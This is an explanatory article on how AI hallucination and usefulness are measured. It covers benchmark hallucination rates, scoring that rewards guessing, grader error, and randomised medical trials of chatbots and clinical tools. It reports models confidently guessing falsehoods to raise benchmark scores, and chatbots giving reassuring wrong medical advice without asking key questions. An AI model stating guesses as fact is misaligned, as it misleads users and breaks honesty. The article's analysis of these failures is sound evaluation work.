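| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | at least 65% | at most 21% |
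| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | 58% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 4% | 48% | about 2% |

The accuracy of Opus 5.5 can be calculated from its score of 48 on the AA-Omniscience Index, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If the model was right on *A* percent of questions and wrong on half of the rest, then *A* − 0.5 × (100 − *A*) = 48, so *A* is about 65. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second on accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, so Astra was right at least as often as Opus 5.5. A journalist who wrote that Astra "hallucinates 59 percent of the time" would therefore overstate its errors per question on this test by a factor of nearly three, and ordinary questions are mostly easier than those on the test.

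This hallucination rate does have an advantage over errors per question, because it stays the same when testers add or remove questions that a model answers correctly. That is useful for a benchmark whose makers keep making it harder. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to show differences between models. Since the rate describes how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, it should also carry over to other sets of questions better than errors per question does, though a model may guess more readily on some subjects than on others.

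But the rate can get worse when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50 percent. A new version learns the answers to 15 of the questions on which the old one abstained but is otherwise the same. It gets 75 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 5, so its rate rises to 20/25, or 80 percent, even though users get many more correct answers and no more false ones.

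A model can also get an excellent rate by answering very few questions. Before the October revision, the lowest rate was 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that is unlikely to have known many of the answers. Anyone quoting the rate should therefore quote accuracy with it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) combined the two when the benchmark came out in November 2025, and reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon now gives more than ten correct answers for every wrong one, even though the easiest questions have been removed.

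### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual benchmark scoring is one reason models state falsehoods when they could admit uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing earns 1/365 of a point on average and abstaining earns nothing. Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. If two models know the same facts, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the one that guesses will score higher. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess when they are unsure.

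Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an abstention might score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues conclude that new hallucination tests will do little good while the well-known benchmarks keep rewarding guesses, and that these benchmarks should change their scoring.

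Their remedy is a penalty for errors, which some school and university entrance exams already use. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points. A model that is right with probability *c* can expect *c* − *k*(1 − *c*) points from answering. This is more than 0 when

*c* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, testers should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 50 percent needs a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90 percent needs a penalty of 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67 percent.

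In the SimpleQA example, even a small penalty changes the ranking. If each wrong answer loses *k* points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*k* and o4-mini scores 24 − 75*k*, so gpt-5-thinking-mini is ahead whenever *k* is more than about 0.04. With a penalty of 1 point, they score −4 and −51, both below the 0 they would get by never answering.

Other scoring rules also contain a threshold, though it is less visible. Wei and colleagues summarise SimpleQA results with an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on attempted ones. An extra answer raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, whose F-score is about 30 percent, a guess raises the expected score if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of being right.

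In its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10 percent, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, a weight of 5 percent. Although accuracy has twice the weight, the index can still penalise guessing heavily if a model is accurate. Such a model has few questions in the denominator of its hallucination rate, so each error raises the rate more. A model with the results of Opus 5.5 would raise its score by answering one more question only if it were at least 84 percent sure of the answer. For a model that got 20 percent right and gave no wrong answers, the threshold would be 38 percent.

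The mathematics in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is hard to dispute, but it shows only that guessing raises scores on these tests, not how much of the guessing in real models comes from the scoring. Developers evidently have a good deal of freedom in how much their models guess. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA when accuracy dominated the leaderboards, and in the autumn of 2026 Google's flagship models had hallucination rates of 4 to 11 percent while OpenAI's, competing on the same leaderboards, had rates of 50 to 59 percent. A defender of the argument could reply that caution still lowers accuracy, since Argon, with the lowest rate, was right on only 48 percent of questions, and Carbon gained ten points of accuracy while its hallucination rate nearly tripled.

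Applying the penalty as Kalai and colleagues propose would measure what a model can do rather than what it normally does. They would state the threshold in every question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75 percent confident. Users hardly ever give such instructions, and a model might follow a stated threshold closely but still guess freely when someone simply asks the question. Kalai and colleagues consider stated thresholds fairer because developers will never agree on an unstated penalty, and a model tuned for one penalty will do badly under another. But to predict ordinary use, testers would have to leave the instruction out and apply the penalty afterwards. They would then need to choose a penalty that reflects the harm errors do to a particular group of users, which Kalai and colleagues consider impractical.

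They also concede that a response can be something other than correct, incorrect or "I don't know". An assistant can say "sometime in autumn" instead of naming a day, hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. These are all honest ways to handle uncertainty, but a grader with only three categories has to force each response into one of them.

### False claims and the answers that contain them

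Closed-book tests ask for one fact at a time, whereas an ordinary reply may contain dozens. For such replies, testers can report either the share of claims that are false or the share of answers with at least one false claim, and the two figures can differ greatly. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 230 financial questions taken from real requests. An automated auditor split the answers into factual claims and checked each one. Depending on the combination, 0.03 to 2.38 percent of claims were hallucinations, and 0.9 to 47.0 percent of answers contained at least one hallucination.

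The two rates can also rank systems differently. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ran on two harnesses, WorkBuddy and Pi. With WorkBuddy, 0.92 percent of its claims and 27.4 percent of its answers were affected, compared with 0.62 and 41.7 percent with Pi. The share of affected answers was higher with Pi because the answers were three times as long, averaging 127 claims. Someone who relies on a whole report would be misled less often with WorkBuddy, while someone who picks out a single figure might do slightly better with Pi. Either rate alone is easy to improve for the wrong reason, since padding an answer with obvious truths lowers the share of false claims and cutting useful detail lowers the share of affected answers.

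It is tempting to convert one rate into the other. If each of an answer's *n* claims is false with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one is false is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 50 claims and a false-claim rate of 2 percent, the formula gives 64 percent. OpenAI published a chart for GPT-5 that can be used to check the formula on real ChatGPT conversations with browsing on. The chart shows the share of claims that were incorrect and the average number of correct claims per response. Together, these give the average total number of claims per response.

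| Model | Incorrect claims | Claims per response | Affected responses, by the formula | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% |

The formula gives three to six times the published figure, partly because the second column counts every incorrect claim, while the last counts only responses with a major one. The last column therefore excludes a response whose only fault is a slightly wrong date. If errors were independent, the published figures would imply that between 14 and 23 percent of incorrect claims were major.

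The other reason is that errors cluster. An assistant that confuses two people with the same name will get the birthplace, the career and the prizes wrong together. An assistant might give 100 answers with ten claims each and make 50 false claims in all. If the false claims fall at random, about 40 answers will contain at least one. If the assistant misunderstood five questions and got all ten claims wrong in each, only five answers will contain false claims.

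Clustering can't account for the whole difference in OpenAI's chart. GPT-5's reasoning model made about 0.34 incorrect claims per response. If all of them had been in the 4.8 percent of responses with a major error, those responses would have contained about seven incorrect claims each, when the average response contained seven and a half claims in total. *AgenticFinBench* counts the same hallucinations at both levels, so its results show roughly how much clustering matters when severity doesn't differ. For DeepSeek on Pi, the formula predicts that 55 percent of answers are affected, and the true figure was 42 percent. For Seed-2.1-pro, which had the most affected answers, it predicts 65 percent, and the true figure was 47 percent. Part of even this smaller discrepancy arises because answers vary in length, which the formula ignores. Severity is therefore probably the main reason the formula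 is so far off for GPT-5, although financial reports and ChatGPT conversations may differ in other ways.

Clustering also matters to anyone who checks answers. In each of the 18 configurations, the worst-affected tenth of questions accounted for between 38 and 93 percent of the claims that the auditor refuted or could not confirm. A user who gets one of those answers has many errors to deal with, but the average rate per claim does not show this concentration.

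### What the grader marks as false

The low rates per claim in *AgenticFinBench* also depend on a narrow definition. The auditor counted a claim as a hallucination only if nothing in the agent's record of searches and calculations supported it and outside evidence contradicted it. In one answer, DeepSeek stated that inflation averaged roughly 3 percent from 1915 to 1970. It had found this figure in someone's reading notes on an investment book, but the book gives about 2.5 percent. The claim is false, but it does not count towards the hallucination rate because the mistake came from the notes. The study records such errors separately and can deduct points for them from its overall quality score.

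This definition makes sense for a developer who wants to know whether the model or the source was at fault. HalluHard uses a broader definition that also counts true statements with bad citations. The choice of definition can greatly change the measured error rate. For GPT-6 Astra, 0.03 percent of claims in the financial study met the narrow definition, but about 16 percent had no support in the agent's records. Most of these unsupported claims were true, and many were background knowledge for a competent model, such as what "cost of capital" means.

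A test also needs a rule for claims that nobody can confirm or refute. For Seed-2.1-pro, 2.1 percent of claims were hallucinations and another 26 percent remained unverified, so anywhere from 2 to 28 percent could be both unsupported and false. A tester who leaves out unverified claims, or counts them as true, rewards a model for making statements that are hard to check.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

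Graders also make mistakes, and when errors are rare these can distort the result badly. Two properties of the grader matter. Its sensitivity is the share of false answers that it marks as false, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct. If the true error rate is *p*, the apparent rate is

*a* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the errors it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for *p* gives a correction that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

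*p* = (*a* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 96 percent marks 8 percent of answers as false. The actual share of false answers is (0.08 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.96 − 1) = 0.04/0.76, or about 5.3 percent. In 1,000 answers, about 53 are false, and the grader flags 42 of them. It also flags 38 of the 947 correct answers, so nearly half of the 80 answers it flags are correct.

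The same grader can hide most of the difference between two models. If a second model has an apparent rate of 5 percent, its corrected rate is 1.3 percent. The first model therefore makes four times as many errors as the second, although its apparent rate is only 1.6 times as high. False alarms alone keep the apparent rate from falling much below 4 percent with this grader, however truthful the model is.

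The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the 96 percent specificity came from experts who rechecked 200 correct answers and found that the grader had marked eight as false. The 95 percent confidence interval for the specificity would then run from about 92 to 98 percent, and the corrected error rate could be anything from 0.4 to 7.6 percent. That range does not include uncertainty about the sensitivity or the uncorrected 8 percent. Money for expert labelling may be better spent on checking the grader than on adding questions.

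Many studies report only how often the grader and human experts agree. In *AgenticFinBench*, the auditor matched the experts' final verdict on 92 percent of the unsupported claims they checked, while two experts matched each other on 90 percent. That is reassuring, but agreement can't go into the formula because it mixes missed errors with false alarms. It can also be high for a useless grader. If one claim in 200 is false, a grader that approves everything agrees with the truth 99.5 percent of the time. *AgenticFinBench* sensibly rechecked every refuted claim before counting it, because when error rates are below 1 percent, even a few false alarms would outnumber the real errors.

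The correction also assumes that the grader treats every model alike. A grader might be more lenient towards answers from its own model family, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored answers in this study and also wrote some of them. When the researchers had a model from an unrelated family rescore 100 of the questions, the estimated favouritism was 0.11 points out of 100, too small to tell apart from zero. That check covered only the overall quality scores, not the verdicts on single claims.

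### Questions that get no answer

Intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in the count. The equivalent for an assistant is to count every question, including those that ended in a refusal, a timeout or the user giving up. The table shows an invented example in which two assistants are each asked 1,000 questions.

| Result | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 799 | 911 |
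| False answer | 51 | 69 |
| Refusal | 60 | 10 |
| Timeout | 50 | 5 |
| User left before the answer was complete | 40 | 5 |

Of the answers that A completed, 6.0 percent were false, compared with 7.0 percent for B. But the questions A failed to finish may have been mainly the difficult ones. Suppose 30 of B's 69 errors were on the 150 questions that A never completed. On the 850 that A did complete, B would have made 39 errors and A 51, so B would have been more truthful on the same questions. Dropping unfinished questions would then compare A on an easier set with B on nearly all of them.

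Keeping those questions in the denominator is not enough, because refusals and timeouts still don't count as false answers. A gives false answers to 5.1 percent of all questions and B to 6.9 percent, so A still looks better, and more crashes would lower its error rate further. Testers should therefore report correct answers, false answers and each kind of missing answer as shares of all questions. B answered 91 percent correctly and A only 80 percent. Whether that outweighs B's 18 extra false answers depends on how much harm a false answer does and on what users do when they get no answer.

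Abandoned conversations are the hardest to classify, since people may leave because the assistant is slow, because they have spotted a mistake, or because the first sentence told them what they needed. If testers have a record of what appeared on the screen, they can grade that. If not, they can report the lowest and highest possible shares of false answers. A's share is 5.1 percent if none of its 40 abandoned conversations contained a false answer, and 9.1 percent if all of them did.

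Developers and researchers often repeat a failed test run until it succeeds. According to the record for one configuration in *AgenticFinBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 on the Pi harness, the researchers selected a successful attempt for each question. That is reasonable for comparing the quality of finished reports, but a user whose first attempt failed would have to notice the failure, wait and try again.

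### Surrogate outcomes

Even a well-counted error rate is usually a surrogate for something that matters more. Medical investigators use surrogates because they are quicker or cheaper to measure than the outcomes patients care about, but surrogates can be badly misleading. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on the placebo.

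That history is why a change that improves the surrogate must also improve the outcome, and a correlation between the two is not enough. For assistants, the equivalent question is whether a change that lowers a benchmark's error rate also leaves users better informed. Training a model to abstain more will lower its errors per question, but users may then turn to a worse source. Training it to cite more pages may raise its score for supported claims, but users who see the links may stop checking. Neither effect on users is certain, and a benchmark cannot detect either.

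Testers can at least check a simple measure against a more laborious one that is closer to what users need. *AgenticFinBench* gave every answer two scores, one based only on a list of points that a good answer should cover and another that also deducted points for false claims. DeepSeek on Pi led on the first score but lost 7.6 points in the factual check and fell to fourth place. The researchers then asked financial experts to compare pairs of answers that the two scores ranked in opposite orders, without telling them the scores or which system wrote each answer. The experts agreed with the score that deducted points for false claims in 66 percent of these pairs and with the other in 20 percent.

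The list of points was therefore a poor substitute for expert judgement wherever the two scores disagreed. On randomly chosen pairs, the factual check helped much less, raising agreement with the experts from 68 to 73 percent, which is about how often the experts agreed with each other. Expert judgement is also a substitute, because none of the experts invested money based on an answer. Only experiments in which people make decisions with an assistant's help can test how its answers affect those decisions.

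## What people conclude when they use an assistant: randomised studies

About a third of US adults asked an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, according to a 2026 poll that *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites. Their conclusions depended on what they typed, which parts of the reply they took in and whether they noticed its mistakes. Researchers can measure these effects with randomised trials, but not with closed-book tests.

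### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, used ten scenarios in which 1,298 UK adults were asked to imagine that they had fallen ill at home. One describes a 20-year-old who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and includes irrelevant details such as his degree in electrical engineering. Participants chose one of five options, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right option for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms, and a participant's conditions counted as right if they included at least one from that list.

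The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web) or a control group. People in the control group could use any source they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a site they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group produced 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

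| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right option | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right option | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

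The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who used the models. If a third of the model users' answers were right, about 47 percent of the control group's were. The control group did not differ significantly from any other group in choosing what to do. Across all four groups, 43 percent of choices were right, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 5.6 percentage points either way, so the trial could have missed a small effect of the models on people's choices, good or bad.

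Summaries of the trial tend not to distinguish these two results. The abstract says that model users were "no better than the control group" on both measures, but they were worse at identifying conditions. On their project page, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The results support that for working out what is wrong, but not for deciding what to do about it.

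### Where the information was lost

When given the whole scenario, the models named a relevant condition 95 percent of the time. In conversation they mentioned one 69 percent of the time on average, and participants then wrote one down in only about a third of their answers. So a lot of information was lost both when participants described the scenario to the models and when they used the models' replies to write their answers.

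The scoring somewhat exaggerates the second loss, because a longer list of conditions is more likely to include a right one. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and participants wrote down 1.33. But participants also chose only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the conditions the models mentioned. Of those conditions, 34.0 percent were on the doctors' list, compared with 38.7 percent of the ones participants wrote down.

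To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about stomach pain without saying where it was or how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

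The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, the model wrote mainly about a single term that had little to do with the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In one conversation, a model recommended a partial US phone number in one reply and the Australian emergency number in another, although the participants were in Britain.

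Participants also used the models differently. Some asked only narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the replies could be. One justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". Another held back some symptoms and used them later to test the model's suggestions. At least one participant noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and got the right answer.

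A New York Times report, republished as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), says that about half the mistakes appeared to result from user error. This seems to misread the 16 in 30, which is the share of conversations with an incomplete first message, whether or not they ended in a mistake. Bean told the newspaper that users shouldn't have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask for what they need, as doctors do. Doctors rely heavily on such questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final ones in 66 cases.

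In the trial's best-known example, two participants with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly. The model told the first to rest in a dark room and the second to go to an emergency department. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages, but sudden onset is medically important, so the model had some reason to answer differently. Its mistake was to give the first participant reassuring advice without asking how the headache had started.

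### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing questions, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually scored above 60 percent, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the exam questions while fewer than 20 percent of its users got the scenario right.

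Some of this lack of correlation is noise, because there were only six exam questions on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain. A model that can answer 80 percent of such questions will score anywhere from about 50 to 100 percent on a set of six, which makes any relationship hard to detect. The gap between exam scores and participants' scores is much firmer evidence. For naming conditions, the exam score was higher in all 30 combinations of model and scenario.

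In a second check, GPT-4o played the patient. The researchers gave it a scenario, told it that it had no medical knowledge and should use short, plain sentences, and had it consult each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients chose the right option 57.3 percent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, both well above the rates for human participants. Their choices also varied far less than those of the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right option or none did.

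The simulation did little to identify the scenarios that people would find difficult. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients chose correctly 10 percentage points more often on one scenario than on another, people did so about 3 points more often. For the other two models the figures were 3 and 2 points, both with wide margins of error. These slopes are a slightly unfair measure, because the simulated scores were nearly all 0 or 100 and the human scores were less extreme, so the slopes would be well below 1 even if both put the scenarios in the same order. That does not explain the results for naming conditions, where the slopes were zero or slightly negative. A tester who used simulated patients to decide which scenarios needed more work would have learned almost nothing about where people misidentify an illness.

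### How pragmatic the trial was

The table rates the trial on the nine PRECIS-2 domains, where 5 is the most pragmatic score. The ratings are illustrative and assume someone wants to use the trial to predict how British adults fare when they ask a consumer chatbot at home about their own symptoms.

| Domain | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 3 | The participants resembled the adult population, but none of them had the illness |
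| Recruitment | 1 | A research platform supplied paid volunteers, and doctors wrote the problems |
| Setting | 3 | People took part online, but in a research interface and not in a product |
| Organisation | 3 | Participants had no training or help, but the models ran without a product's instructions and features |
| Flexibility of delivery | 4 | Participants wrote what they liked, for as long as they liked, after at least one message |
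| Flexibility of adherence | 5 | Nobody pressed them to accept the advice |
| Follow-up | 2 | They recorded their conclusions and confidence at once, and nobody checked on them later |
| Primary outcome | 4 | Choosing where to seek care matters directly to patients, though here nobody had to act on the choice |
| Primary analysis | 4 | The analysis kept people in their assigned groups, with some exclusions |

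The analysis excludes 98 participants whom the researchers replaced because GPT-4o or Llama 3 failed to respond in time. A test of a product would have counted those failures. Another 101 people dropped out after starting the main task, in similar numbers from each group.

The trial is much more pragmatic than a closed-book test, but its main weakness is that the participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI evaluation at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may ask about made-up scenarios differently from how they ask about their own health. This could bias the results in either direction. Someone with real stomach pain knows where it hurts and can answer questions that the scenario doesn't cover, which would help the model. But they may also be frightened or in a hurry, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out this stress.

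### Whether newer models would do better

OpenAI objected that the trial tested a model it has since retired. A spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are far less likely to make common mistakes and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Both claims rest on OpenAI's own data, but the second is directly relevant because follow-up questions could recover much of the information users leave out.

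Better questions from the model would not help users pick out the relevant condition from its replies, though. Participants named a relevant condition about half as often as the models mentioned one. Suppose a newer model asked good enough questions to mention a relevant condition 95 percent of the time, as the older models did when given the whole scenario. If users still named one only half as often, they would do so about 47 percent of the time, about the same as the control group. To do clearly better than a search engine, the model would also have to make its best suggestion easier to recognise.

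Several tests in 2026 used newer models but replaced the users with written messages. *CARE-Bench* cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) put 17 scenarios to GPT-5.2 and four models from Anthropic and Google, first in an exam-like format and then as messages a patient might send. Accuracy rose from 63.6 to 70.1 percent with the patient-style messages. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* examined whether newer models ask the key questions before giving advice, with and without a short instruction. These tests can show how current models respond to a given message, but not whether people would send that message or understand the reply. Bean and colleagues say it is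 unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between how the model performs alone and how it performs with a user.

### Support for clinicians in Nairobi

Two studies at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested GPT-4o in a tool for clinicians called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. AI Consult reads the record as the officer fills it in and shows a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

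*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) analysed 39,849 visits from early 2025. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. A panel of 108 doctors read the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. In the main study period, they found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Treatment errors were very common in both groups, occurring in about 57 percent of visits without the tool and about 49 percent with it.

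In the first month, treatment errors were only 4 percent lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance, and clinicians often left the problems behind red warnings uncorrected. Penda then coached them, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how often they left a warning unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. The 13 percent reduction in treatment errors therefore reflects both the tool and a campaign to make people use it. That campaign would lower the study's PRECIS-2 score for adherence.

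The doctors on the panel judged only what was in the notes, and they often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. GPT-4.1's ratings of the notes showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, 21.5 percent. Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. About 60 percent of patients did not answer. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

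In a later trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 percent) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 percent) whose clinician did not.

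After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher. The direction probably changed because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the group with the tool and 401 to the control group. The confidence interval runs from 45 percent lower odds to 8 percent higher, so the trial can't show whether the tool prevented any failures. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial on the assumption that the tool would halve the failure rate. A later calculation suggested that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

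As in the earlier study, the notes improved. The odds that a panel of Kenyan family doctors would rate the diagnosis and treatment plan more highly were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the two groups did not clearly differ in how well they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs. The trial was closer to ordinary practice than Penda's earlier campaign because it used no special incentives to make clinicians follow the advice. It also began four days after the earlier study ended, with newly drawn groups. Some control clinicians had therefore probably used the tool before and learned from it, which would make the groups more alike.

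### When doctors judge the notes and when they see the patient

The trial may have found better notes without clearly better outcomes because it was too small, or because notes are a poor measure of good care. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined patients and wrote a care plan, then revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A doctor at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which was which.

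The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said after 95 percent of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. The doctors who had seen the patients judged that 64 percent of the original plans contained an error. The rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 points lower, a difference well within the range of chance. The share of plans that omitted a needed drug fell by 2.5 points, but the number of tests that the doctors considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per hundred patients. Laboratory results showed that health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests after the model's comments but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

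Academic doctors then reviewed the notes for 59 of these patients, chosen mostly because the first doctor saw serious harm or a large change between the two plans. The share of plans in which they found errors was 15.8 percentage points lower after revision. The doctors who had met these 59 patients found a reduction of only 3.6 points, which was not significant.

This suggests that studies based on written records, including the one by Korom and colleagues, may overstate how much an AI tool improves care. A language model is good at making a plan look complete and consistent with the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes can't tell what the health worker failed to ask. Another possible explanation is that the academic doctors, who had more training, were right to value the extra treatment that the model recommended for patients with high blood pressure, who accounted for much of the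 disagreement. Abaluck and colleagues can't determine which explanation is correct, and their sample of 59 specially chosen patients is small.

### Why the studies reached different results

The trials with the public and the studies in clinics seem to contradict each other, but they compared different things.

| Study | Who used the model | Compared with | Outcome | Result with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
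| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public | Search engines, the NHS website, their own knowledge | Conditions named | Worse |
| | | | Option chosen | No clear difference |
| Korom and colleagues | Clinical officers, with coaching | Colleagues without the tool | Errors found in notes | Fewer |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinical officers, without coaching | Colleagues without the tool | Quality of notes | Better |
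| | | | Treatment failure in 14 days | No clear difference |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Community health workers | Their own plan before the model's comments | Errors, judged from notes | Fewer |
| | | | Errors, judged by a doctor who saw the patient | Little change |

The strength of the model can't explain much of this, because the British trial and both Nairobi studies used versions of GPT-4o. The comparator matters a great deal. In Britain, the control group had a free, carefully edited medical website, and people who used a model mostly used it instead of that website. In Nairobi, the tool was added to a trained clinician's usual work. An assistant that is right fairly often can easily be worse than the website and still add something to the clinician's work. The comparator also changes over time. Search engines seldom showed AI summaries when Bean and colleagues collected their data,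 but a control group that searches the web today may also be reading a language model's answer.

The users' expertise probably matters because AI Consult takes its information from a record that a trained person has written, so nobody has to work out what to ask. It also interrupts the user when it finds a serious problem. These two features remove or reduce both of the losses in the British trial. Expertise alone is not enough, since the Nigerian health workers also had three years of training and gained little by the strictest measure.

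The results differ most clearly by which outcome was measured. In all three clinic studies, the notes looked better with the model's help. When researchers assessed patients more directly, by examination, laboratory test or follow-up call, they found small differences or none distinguishable from chance. A developer could therefore get a favourable result by choosing to have experts assess the notes.

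### Whether users notice false answers

People's opinion of an assistant does not reliably show whether it helped them. In the British trial, participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical questions, although they were worse at identifying the illness. The Nigerian health workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5 percent of visits, but over half of them agreed at the end of the study that it had made errors. Reporting an error meant extra paperwork, which may partly explain the low rate.

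The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and they followed about a third. They were only slightly more likely than chance to follow the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's, so the advice they followed was on average little better than the model's advice as a whole. Companies often say that this kind of human check will catch an AI system's mistakes.

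Users can also err by ignoring correct advice. In Nairobi, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red warnings and rated 92 percent of them as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20 percent of cases, and the experts judged 72 percent of all decisions to follow or disregard it unjustified. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), an earlier evaluation of such a tool in African primary care, found that clinicians adopted harmful and beneficial suggestions at different rates. Risks in the clinicians' original notes disappeared completely in only 8 percent of visits.

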